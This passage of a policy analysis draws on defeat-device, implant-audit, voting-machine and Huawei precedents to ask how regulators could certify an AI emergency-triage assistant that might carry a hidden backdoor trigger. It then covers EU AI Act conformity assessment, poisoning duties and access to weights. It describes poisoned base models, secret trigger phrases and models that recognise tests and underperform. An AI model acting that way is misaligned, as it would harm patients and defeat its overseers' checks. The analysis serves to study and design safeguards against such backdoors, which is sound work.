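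American law already had two rules against this. One bans defeat devices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* defines an auxiliary emission control device as any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature in order to adjust the emissions controls. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes those controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions apply where, for example, the official test substantially includes those conditions or the device protects the vehicle from damage.

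The other rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011), was in force while Volkswagen was selling the cars. It required manufacturers to list every auxiliary device, state what it sensed and controlled, justify it, and explain why it was not a defeat device. A similar rule in the Code for heavy-duty engines requires manufacturers to disclose the algorithms and design strategies that operate both during the test and outside it.

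Volkswagen did not declare its software. A duty to declare does not stop a company that is willing to lie, but it makes the omission itself an offence, so the regulator does not have to argue about whether the device was justified. The EPA also stopped relying on the standard test. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency told all manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices*, the EPA may test vehicles in any driving conditions that are reasonably likely in normal use. The extra testing led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of failing to declare at least eight auxiliary devices in about 104,000 diesel vehicles.

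The EU's ban, in Article 5 of Regulation 715/2007, did not prevent the fraud either. From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments. Traffic, route and driver vary from trip to trip, so software has more trouble recognising such a test. But the rules limit the test to certain temperatures and altitudes, and a car could behave differently outside them.

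Testing the triage assistant in ordinary use would help if the trigger comes up often. One road trip exposed a Volkswagen because the trigger was present for almost the whole trip. Running the assistant on a hospital's current records could expose a trigger tied to a date that has now passed, but it would probably miss a trigger phrase that appears in one record in 100,000.

The wording of the American ban is also worth copying because it applies to what a device does, regardless of why it is there. A rule against understating urgency in conditions a hospital can reasonably expect would cover accidental triggers as well as planted ones.

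The duty to declare is harder to apply to the triage model. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the hidden logic and could have listed it, but the triage maker knows only some of the conditions that change its model's behaviour.

| Conditional behaviour | Can the maker declare it? |
|---|---|
| A rule in ordinary code that marks every newborn as urgent | Yes, because the maker wrote it |
| Extra caution with very short records, which the maker trained in | Yes, from its training records |
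| Refusals that the base model's developer trained in | Only if the developer documented them or the maker's tests found them |
| Worse ratings for letters from one clinic | Only if somebody noticed |
| A phrase that an attacker planted upstream | No |

An honest list can therefore be incomplete, so an omission is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it was against Volkswagen. The regulator could ask the maker to declare every condition it built in or has found and to describe how it searched, and could penalise it for leaving out something it knew. Such a declaration might still miss the important part. If CrowdStrike's guess about DeepSeek-R1 is right, the developer could have declared that it trained the model on political values without knowing that this weakened the code the model wrote for certain clients.

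American law also puts the burden of proof on a carmaker under investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the carmaker must satisfy the EPA that its design does not unnecessarily weaken the emissions controls. It can do that by opening its code and explaining each rule. If the maker of the triage system carried the same burden, it would in effect have to prove that no trigger exists, which nobody can do.

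### PIP and the announced audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet medical quality standards. EU law required a notified body to audit PIP's quality system, and the company hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to do this. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing.

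Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using an approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical device directive of the time had required of TÜV. The EU court ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

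The trade publication Informa Pharma Intelligence, in *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*, complained that the judgment raised more questions than it answered. The European Commission had already recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted two months after the judgment, made these audits mandatory, but only at least once every five years. Under Annex IX, the notified body must keep its plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer, test a sample of devices and, where appropriate, visit suppliers.

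It is hard to know how much fraud these audits have prevented, because deterred fraud leaves no trace. The minimum frequency, one surprise visit every five years, is also low. If a notified body visited exactly that often, a fraud that began at a random moment would run for an average of two and a half years before the next surprise visit.

An unannounced visit helps when people would need time to hide something. At the triage maker's offices, it could reveal altered training logs or a dataset that the maker had not declared. At a hospital, an inspector could compare the hash of the installed model with that of the certified file before anyone had time to replace the installed model with the certified one. The AI Act has its own inspection powers. A surprise visit does not help against a model that recognises tests, because the model relies on the content of the input, not on advance notice.

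The PIP remedy is also limited by how little material a backdoor needs. PIP was replacing its main raw material, so an auditor could have seen the substitution in its invoices. Neither Souly and colleagues' 250 documents nor AISLE's few hours of training would stand out in a company's accounts. And if someone tampered with the base model before the triage maker downloaded it, the evidence is on premises that the maker's notified body may have no right to enter.

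### Whether the certifier pays

After PIP went bankrupt, patients sought compensation from TÜV, the company that had certified it, and courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, while every German court that had considered the question by then had ruled in TÜV's favour. A French appeal court reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

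The EU Court held that notified bodies take part in certification to protect patients, but left the conditions for damages to national law. National courts may not treat such claims worse than comparable domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, since nothing had given TÜV reason to suspect PIP. In another PIP case in 2020, the court accepted that German law can make a notified body liable to patients.

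The same question could arise for the triage assistant. A small maker might not survive a large claim, and the developer of a free base model may be abroad and have no contract with anyone, so the certifier would be the obvious defendant. A certifier that had to pay for every hidden trigger would be insuring against something it could not detect, and might reasonably refuse to certify such products. Liability for negligence is easier to justify. The certifier would pay if it had skipped a check that would probably have worked, such as comparing the hash of the installed file, but not if it had failed to guess a secret phrase.

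The duty to act on evidence would also work well for AI models if the regulator defines what counts as evidence. A published report of conditional behaviour in the base model should count, and so should a mismatched hash. A single scanner flag is weaker evidence, because only about 12% of flagged models in the earlier example had a trigger. The regulator could reasonably require the certifier to investigate such a flag without requiring it to withdraw the certificate immediately.

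### Voting machines and software independence

Many American counties once used touchscreen voting machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. Software that changed a vote could also change the record, and a recount would then repeat the false total. Princeton researchers demonstrated such an attack on a widely used machine in 2006, using software that could stay inactive during pre-election tests. That November, about 18,000 electronic ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, showed no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Investigators found no software fault that explained the blank votes, and many experts blame a confusing screen layout, but nobody could settle the question without a paper record of what voters had intended.

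*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a way to avoid having to trust a voting system's software. A system is *software-independent* if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The published version (Rivest, 2008) gives the example of optical scanning, in which voters mark paper ballots and a machine counts them. Even if the scanner's software is faulty or malicious, officials can check the result by counting the ballots by hand.

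To conform to the federal guidelines for voting machines, a system must now be software-independent, according to Copswiki's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, a campaign group's summary. The law that created the guidelines made them voluntary, as the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021) explains, and each state decides whether to require conformity.

Paper voting records help only if somebody checks them. The Technical Guidelines Development Committee's *Draft Chapter on Auditability* (2007), written for an earlier version of the guidelines, says that software independence makes wrong behaviour detectable in principle, but warns that officials will not reliably catch it without good audits.

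An audit can rely on a small sample of paper ballots. Suppose a machine count shows one of two candidates winning by 10 percentage points. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so the software must have switched at least 5% of the ballots to reverse the result. If it did, officials who draw 60 paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it have about a 95% chance of finding at least one switched vote. For a margin of 1 point, they need about 600 ballots for the same chance. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand, which confirmed the winner.

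Some voting machines print a paper ballot from choices made on a screen, and the printout protects the election only if voters read it. Verified Voting, an American group that campaigns for secure elections, argued in comments on the guidelines that records many voters cannot check in practice do not provide real software independence. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether voters would catch errors in a mock election, using machines that deliberately printed one wrong choice on every ballot. Only about 7% of participants reported the error to a poll worker.

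Software independence looks the most useful of the four remedies for a model that nobody can fully inspect, because it does not require anyone to find the trigger. The hospital needs a record of the patient's condition that the assistant cannot influence, such as an assessment that a nurse makes before seeing the assistant's rating. A nurse who only confirms the rating may miss an error, just as a voter may when glancing at a printout.

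Small samples are enough to check an election because it has a single outcome, which a few wrong votes seldom change. The hospital's problem is harder because each patient's rating matters by itself. Sixty blind assessments would probably expose a fault that affects 5% of patients, but would almost certainly miss a fault that affects 1 in 100,000. To be sure of catching the rarer fault, the nurse would have to see every patient whom the assistant rates as non-urgent.

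Detection may also come too late. Rivest and Wack define a stronger form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. Paper ballots make this possible because they still exist after the count. A hospital cannot undo the hours a heart attack patient spent in a queue, so the blind assessment has to take place while treatment can still help.

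### Huawei's source code

In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the equipment it sold to British telephone companies. Huawei owned the centre, known as HCSEC, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supervised its technical work, and an oversight board reported on it every year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. By 2018, the board could give only "limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*.

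Part of the problem was that the centre's staff read source code, while the equipment ran binaries, the files that a build process produces from source code. The staff had to know that the code they read produced the binaries in British networks, so they tried to confirm this by rebuilding the binaries and comparing the results with Huawei's. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in March 2019 that this had not worked at any useful scale because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools did not give the same output every time, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments.

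This could happen without deception. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects it found to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

Pressure from the board brought some progress. The *Annual Report 2020* said that the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. But the board called this a "bespoke project" and doubted that it would last, because matching was still not a normal result of Huawei's build process. The *Annual Report 2021* found further progress on matching but no overall improvement in software quality. In July 2020, the government had decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions were forcing the company to redesign its products, and the National Cyber Security Centre feared that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of them.

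One part of this problem is much easier for a model, because the laboratory tests the same weights that the hospital runs, and a hash shows within minutes whether the two files are identical. But inspectors can't read weights the way the centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, in which they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone. The closest equivalent to source code is the model's training data and scripts. To check that these produced the weights, an inspector would have to repeat the training or rely on one of the partial proofs described earlier. The board also pointed out that a match between source code and binary is no evidence that the software is secure. Similarly, a perfect training record would be no evidence that the model is secure.

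The board's use of "limited assurance" is a good precedent because it shows that a regulator can publish a graded judgement and lower it as evidence accumulates. But the board could give even limited assurance only because, through the centre's work, it understood Huawei's defects well enough for the National Cyber Security Centre to tell the company what to fix in an emergency. A regulator that suspects a hidden trigger in the triage assistant lacks that understanding, so it has less reason to offer the same assurance.

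A permanent laboratory with access to the product is also worth copying, though it is expensive. According to the *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, or about one per employee. Variants add to the work. In 2019, the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station across four British operators. If the triage maker fine-tunes a separate model for each hospital, a laboratory cannot simply reuse its findings from one hospital at the next. The maker could reduce this work by selling every hospital the same file.

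## Carrying out a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many medical devices. Before a system is sold, its provider, the company that markets it under its own name, must show that it meets these requirements. The triage maker is the provider of its assistant, and a notified body would check the maker's work.

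### Dates and standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

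Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the system of a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting one standard on risk management (prEN 18228) and one on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). Assessors should check that the Official Journal lists the final version before they rely on either. They should also check whether the clause on tampered pre-trained models sets a minimum detection rate, because a standard that only requires "a scan" would allow one that misses most triggers.

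If the triage maker lawfully sells its first unit before the requirements apply, it can keep selling units of the same design without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes that design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption gives the maker a reason to sell early and then leave the design unchanged, even if a better-documented base model becomes available.

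### Classifying the system and choosing a procedure

An AI system can be high-risk for two reasons. Article 6(1) covers products, and safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and the triage of emergency patients.

The triage assistant qualifies on both grounds. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess devices in both classes. The assistant is probably class III, because a patient with a heart attack could die if it put them in the wrong queue. A notified body examines the technical documentation of every class III device, but only of representative devices in class IIa.

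Where both grounds apply, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the product law's procedure, here the one for medical devices, but it has no matching rule for the dates. On a literal reading, the Annex III date of 2 December 2027 would apply to the assistant. That is eight months before the date for medical devices, so a careful maker would prepare for it.

Negotiators considered exempting medical devices from the high-risk rules but decided against it, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026). The Commission can still limit particular requirements where a product law gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The assessor should check whether any of these limits affect the duties on poisoning.

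Most stand-alone systems are never assessed by a notified body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, worked out which procedure applies to which system. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need a notified body. Providers of the rest must use "internal control", which means checking their own documents and processes. If software that ranks emergency calls does not count as a medical device, its provider can therefore approve it without outside review, even if it runs on the same base model as the triage assistant. Under this procedure, no outsider has a right to ask about hidden triggers before sale, though a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on the market, can ask afterwards.

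Some providers may conclude that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that these providers must still document that conclusion and register the system. Authorities may ask to see the reasoning.

Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in the rules for custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no outside assessment even when the risk is high, so AI in them falls outside the high-risk category under Article 6(1). Something similar could happen if a hospital fine-tuned a triage model for its own patients, since medical device law lets health institutions make some devices for themselves without a notified body. Annex III would still make the hospital's model high-risk, but the hospital would assess it itself.

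The triage maker needs a notified body with the right competence. Existing medical device bodies may assess the AI requirements if authorities have already checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that date as 27 July 2026, so the deadline is 27 January 2028. A new list of codes will show what each body can assess, and the maker should look for AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0301, for generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models. No code covers the ability to inspect a model's weights, so the maker has to ask about that separately.

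### Reviewing the maker's file

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether what remains is acceptable. Experiments on poisoned and altered models have made a tampered base model a foreseeable risk, so a risk file that omits it is incomplete. The article also requires tests against thresholds that the provider has set in advance, which suits a claim about rates, such as fewer than one dangerous underrating in 1,000 records. An assessor should check when the provider chose the threshold, since a provider that has already seen the results can choose one that its system passes.

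The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but nobody knows the probability that a given base model contains a trigger. The maker can show how much its conclusion depends on the assumed figure. With a scan that detects 70% of triggers and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the calculation gives:

| Assumed chance of a trigger before the scan | Chance after a clean scan |
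|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.4% |

If the risk is acceptable only in the top row, the file needs evidence for the 0.1%.

Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative and to suit the place where the system will be used. An assessor can therefore ask for test records from the hospitals that will use the assistant, including referral letters from nearby clinics. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, argues in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that these bodies may also need well-documented independent data for extra tests.

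The base model's original training data are harder to deal with. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Read literally, this includes data that the triage maker has never seen. An assessor who insisted on them would have to reject nearly every product built on another company's model, but looking only at the maker's emergency cases would ignore a likely source of the trigger. It seems better to assess the emergency cases under Article 10 and treat the unknown earlier data as a poisoning risk under Article 15. A provider whose training data fail under Article 10 must retrain before it can reapply, and another round of fine-tuning might not remove a trigger from the base model.

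The technical documentation must describe any pre-trained model the provider used and how the provider changed it. It must also cover the origin of the data, the cybersecurity measures and the tests, with dated and signed reports. For the triage assistant, the assessor should expect the hash of the downloaded model, the hash of the finished model and a log of every training step between them. Small companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, though they can still ask for more evidence.

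Some of that evidence may have to come from the base model's developer. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking the duty. This gives the triage maker some legal leverage over the developer of a free general-purpose model, but the developer may be outside the EU and may never have heard of the maker. If the developer refuses, the maker should record the refusal in the file.

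The notified body also examines the maker's quality management system, which is its procedures for developing, testing and monitoring products. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection of a black-box system is inconclusive, so an assessor must also look at how the company handles changes and surprises. They criticised the original Act for not requiring this review for some products, and the Commission's draft of the Omnibus for dropping the rules on testing the system itself when it added the review. The final law requires both the review and the testing.

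### What the duty on poisoning requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. It names data poisoning and "model poisoning", which is tampering with pre-trained components used in training, such as the triage maker's downloaded model.

Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning. This wording counts against a strict reading, under which a system with a backdoor breaks the law whatever its provider did, because it did not withstand the attack. A duty to respond to attacks would be pointless if every successful attack already put the provider in breach.

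Article 15 is therefore better read as requiring appropriate measures against triggers, not a model free of them. No court has ruled on this, since the duty does not apply yet. On this reading, a maker complies if it took good precautions and does not comply if it took none, whether or not its model contains a trigger. The Act therefore also demands less proof that a model has no triggers than Seth and Sankarapu's low rating of its conformity assessments suggests.

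A separate part of Article 15 covers accidental triggers, which involve no attacker. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The assessor can ask what the maker did about a trigger without knowing how it arose.

| Measure | Good evidence for the triage assistant | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The base model's hash matches the official release, and two people must approve any change to the weights | A statement that the developer is reputable |
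| Detect | A laboratory scanned the base model and the finished model, and measured its detection and false-alarm rates | 10,000 clean test cases and no scan |
| Respond and resolve | A named person can suspend the assistant, and staff have practised triage without it | A plan to fine-tune any trigger away |
| Control for | A nurse assesses every patient rated non-urgent without seeing the rating | A nurse who confirms the rating on the screen |

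The AI Act treats a system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The assessor should check that the provider's declaration covers model poisoning as well as ordinary software security. The triage assistant cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

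### Access to data, models and source code

In the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, *Annex VII* contains the access rules for notified bodies and *Article 74* contains those for market surveillance authorities. The Omnibus did not loosen either set.

| Who asks | For what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Training, validation and test data | Relevant and necessary for its tasks |
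| Notified body | Further evidence or tests | Needed for a proper assessment |
| Notified body | The model and its parameters | Necessary, on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient" |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data | Relevant and necessary for its tasks |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | Necessary, on a reasoned request, when tests and audits "have been exhausted or proved insufficient" |

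The notified body's rule is stricter than the authority's because it requires other checks to have been exhausted and to have proved insufficient, while the authority's rule requires only one of the two. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, stress that an authority must also show that it needs the source code. They note that the Act gives no examples of when these conditions are met.

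It is unclear whether "source code" includes a model's weights, since nobody writes them by hand. An authority may not need to settle this, because the EU's general market surveillance law lets it buy a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it. A purchased copy of the triage assistant would include the weights if it runs on a hospital's own computers, but not if the hospital reaches it over the internet, because the weights then stay with the maker.

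Under Article 75, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a system's general-purpose base model can also apply to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office must, within 30 days, supply whatever information it considers relevant. The article gives no such right to notified bodies, which assess the assistant before sale, so they have less access to information about its base model than the authority that investigates it later.

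### Whether the limits of testing justify access

Suppose the maker of the triage assistant offers 10,000 clean test cases but refuses to hand over the assistant's weights. The notified body can reply that an assistant with a rare trigger would probably pass the same tests, so they may be insufficient evidence about poisoning even if they are excellent evidence about ordinary errors.

It is harder to show that the notified body has "exhausted" other means, because a tester can always run another test, but Annex VII requires it to exhaust only *reasonable* means. Asking doctors to check 300,000 records for one product would not be reasonable, and even that would not reveal a trigger that appears in none of them. The notified body should run a planned set of tests, calculate which triggers those tests could have missed, and include the calculation in its request.

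The maker could argue that the notified body does not need access. If Article 15 requires measures rather than a clean model, the body can check those measures from records (the hash comparison, the scan report and the nurse's instructions). This argument is good if an independent laboratory did the scan, but much weaker if the maker did, because the notified body cannot judge whether a detection measure works without repeating it or testing it on planted triggers.

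Inconclusive evidence can still help a notified body assess conformity, as the law requires it to do. This answers another argument a maker could make, that access cannot be necessary if inspection would not settle whether the model has a trigger. A clean scan by a good method lowers the chance of a trigger much more than 10,000 clean tests do, though it might achieve almost nothing against a careful attacker. A notified body that requests the weights should therefore name the inspection method and give its detection rate for the kinds of trigger in question, because its case for access is poor if it cannot.

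The other objection is trade secrecy, which Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report was a concern for companies including Microsoft and Google while the EU was drafting the Act. Annex VII makes access subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets, but that law permits disclosures that other EU law requires. Trade secrecy therefore affects how the inspection takes place more than whether it does. For example, a laboratory could examine the fine-tuned weights in a secure enclave and give the notified body only the results. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou also cite critics who fear that confidentiality will keep information about AI systems from the public.

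On balance, the limits of testing can satisfy the access condition, provided that the notified body has done the reasonable tests and has an inspection method that adds to what they show. But it may not need to make this argument, because Annex VII also lets it require "further evidence" or further tests from the provider without first exhausting other options. On that wording, it could require the provider to commission a scan from an independent laboratory. The notified body would never handle the weights, and if the provider refused, it could withhold the certificate for lack of evidence. It should use this power first and request the weights only if it distrusts the laboratory's result.

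### A certificate for the triage assistant

Most of Annex VII's rules on what a certificate must include do not apply to products covered by other EU laws. The triage assistant would receive a medical device certificate, which usually covers a product wherever it is sold in the EU. Because a rate claim holds only for records like those tested, the notified body can make the certificate conditional on a new test at each hospital.

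The following draft uses invented results.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Product | "Triage assistant, version 2.1. The hash in the annex identifies the exact model file." |
| Errors | "The assistant rated 3,000 random records from Hospital A, dated January to June 2028. It rated no patient who needed immediate care as non-urgent. With 95% confidence, such errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 records like these." |
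| Search for triggers | "Laboratory L scanned this file and found nothing. In blind trials on similar models, its method found 42 of 60 planted triggers and raised no false alarm on 59 clean models. The annex gives the results for each kind of trigger." |
| Origin | "The base model matches its developer's official release. We have not examined the data on which the developer trained it." |
| Limits | "We do not certify that the model is free of hidden triggers." |
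| Conditions | "A nurse who has not seen the rating assesses every patient rated non-urgent within 15 minutes. Before another hospital uses the assistant, the maker repeats the error test on 3,000 of that hospital's records." |
| End | "This certificate ends on 30 June 2029, or earlier if anyone changes the model file." |

The notified body has no authority over the hospital, so the maker must put the nurse's assessment in its instructions for use, which the AI Act requires the hospital to follow. If the hospital cannot find enough nurses to follow them, it should not use the assistant.

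A certificate that left out the possibility of a hidden trigger would make the scan look more conclusive than it was. Some manufacturers will object that no hospital would buy a product with such a warning on its certificate. But every competing product built on an open-weight model has the same weakness, and a hospital that knows about it has a reason to pay for the nurse.

### Three possible reforms

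The EU could require certificates to state a level of assurance, as its cybersecurity certificates already do with the levels basic, substantial and high. Hospitals could compare these labels easily, but a label would hide the difference between an assistant with thorough error tests and no scan, and one with a good scan and few tests. Figures like those in the draft are more useful to a regulator. This reform hardly needs a new law, since a notified body can already describe its evidence and attach conditions.

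A certificate could also expire whenever the model changes. At present, a change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act only if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the maker's plan includes retraining on new records every three months, poisoned records could enter the training data without a new assessment.

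However, automatic expiry might lead a maker that discovers a dangerous error to delay the correction to keep its certificate. The rule could instead require the maker to repeat the scan and a fixed set of tests after each change, rather than the whole assessment. It could allow urgent corrections immediately if a nurse assesses every patient until the results are in.

The most ambitious reform would make white-box review mandatory where a single failure could kill someone. The Omnibus sets a partial precedent by letting the AI Office order access to certain systems under its supervision without having to try other means first. The clause does not specify whether access includes the weights, and the power does not cover medical devices.

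Mandatory review would catch some triggers that tests miss, but most of the products it flagged would probably not contain one. A flag should therefore lead to further investigation rather than automatic refusal. Notified bodies would also need staff who can inspect models, or laboratories to do it for them.

The Commission could achieve much of this without amending the Act again. It must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could name an independent scan with published error rates as an appropriate way to detect poisoning in life-critical systems. Makers would then have a strong reason to supply a scan at the start. The guidelines would also help with stand-alone systems, whose providers must meet Article 15 even though no notified body checks them.

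## Auditing developers under frontier safety frameworks

The triage maker could replace its downloaded model with a more capable one accessed through a frontier developer's online service. The assistant might then make fewer ordinary errors, but the maker would lose white-box access. Its main evidence about hidden triggers would come from checks by the developer or an outside auditor.

The EU and three American states require certain AI developers to write a *frontier safety framework*, a policy for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. An outside auditor can examine the model itself or check only whether the company followed its policy. A company can follow its policy exactly and still release a model with a hidden trigger if the policy does not require anyone to look for one.

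These laws cover few models. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³, or about 1/160 of that threshold. The EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The maker's current base model therefore probably falls outside all four laws. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day also pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation.

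### The EU's outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out in detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

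Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have qualified outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe. The second is for a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with a four-week search.

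The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safety measures. With that access, they could fit probes or try to reconstruct triggers. But the Code requires access to activations only "as appropriate", so a developer can argue that access to outputs is enough. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

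The Code's provisions on deceptive models cover only part of the problem. Evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving them, for instance by recognising the test and deliberately underperforming. This helps against models that recognise tests, but a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase can stay hidden even when the model does not recognise the test. A developer could meet the requirement without searching for such a phrase.

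The Code covers poisoning more directly in two places. It lists reviewing training data for signs of poisoning as one example of how a developer might gather information. Appendix 4.4, on insider threats, is stricter and requires the developer to check its training data for signs of tampering or reduce the risk of sabotage another way. However, developers need not apply the Code's security measures, including this one, to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. The developer of the second-best open-weight model can therefore skip the check, even though hospitals may build on that model.

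Before releasing a model, the developer must judge whether its risks are acceptable and, if they are not, reduce them or hold the model back. It normally judges this using risk tiers defined by the model's capabilities. A hidden trigger may not raise any capability score, so it may not move the model into a higher tier. The Code lets developers include the model's *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, in the tier definitions, so a developer could make a confirmed trigger a reason to hold the model back.

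The list of risks always includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A secret loyalty in a popular chatbot could count as manipulation, but a trigger phrase that makes a model delay patients at one hospital would probably not count as any of the four.

Outside evaluators under the Code therefore check the model only for systemic risks. The Code does not require an outsider to audit the company as a whole. Someone must assure the board, or another independent body, that the company's risk processes are adequate, but outside auditors help only "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and gives developers a checklist for dividing them.

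The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would keep the developer from learning which triggers the inspectors tried. A notified body must exhaust other tests before it requests a model's parameters, but the regulation does not require this of the Commission.

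The European Commission's powers over AI developers are new, and its evaluation staff is small. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people the week before (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

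### Three state laws and one audit

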